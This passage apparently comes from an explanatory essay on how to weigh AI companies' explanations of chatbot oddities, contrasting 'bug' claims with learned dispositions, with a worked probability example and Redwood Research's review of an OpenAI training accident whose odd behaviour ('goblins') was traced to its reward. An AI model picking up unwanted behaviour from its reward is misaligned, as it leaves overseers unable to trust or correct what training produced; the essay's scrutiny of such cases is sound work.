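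The criteria also work better for establishing how an oddity happened than for establishing anyone's motives. The evidence in Grok's row is some of the strongest, but it doesn't show whether anyone at xAI approved the change.

Companies have good reasons to prefer blaming bugs for a chatbot's odd behavior. A bug sounds like an accident that an engineer has already fixed, whereas a learned disposition suggests that the company does not fully control what its training produces and that the next model may have the same problem. Calling something a bug can also hide a deliberate choice that customers would resent, such as giving them worse answers to save computing power.

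Outside checks like John Zachary Fitch's on Codex and Vanik's on Claude Code can expose a company's false explanation, and customers may then be angrier about the explanation than about the fault. But outsiders can disprove only specific claims, and "looping bug" was too vague for anyone to contradict from a log file.

A vague statement that a bug caused an incident is weak evidence if the company would have made it anyway. Suppose, with invented percentages, that bugs and training are equally likely causes, and that companies blame a bug in 95% of the cases where a bug was the cause and 60% of the cases where training was. The statement then raises the probability of a bug only from 50% to 61%. A dated account that others can reproduce can be much stronger evidence. If companies publish one for 60% of real bugs but could get away with a false one in only 2% of the other cases, it raises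 the probability to 97%.

An admission that embarrasses the company deserves more trust. OpenAI had little to gain by tracing the goblins to its own reward, and Google could have kept quiet about a small training run that never reached a user. But a company can admit a mistake and still understate its effects, so Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's training accident distinguishes three ways to treat evidence that a company does not share. A reader can assume it supports the company, ignore it, or assume the company has published only what helps its case.

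On the first assumption, the reviewer found OpenAI's account very reasonable. The account looked somewhat worse when the reviewer ignored the unshared evidence, and on the third assumption it was "absolutely not convincing". OpenAI had shown Redwood Research an early draft and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. It did not reveal how much reinforcement learning the models had received, which is commercially sensitive, and without that figure outsiders can't calculate how much the accident could have taught the models.
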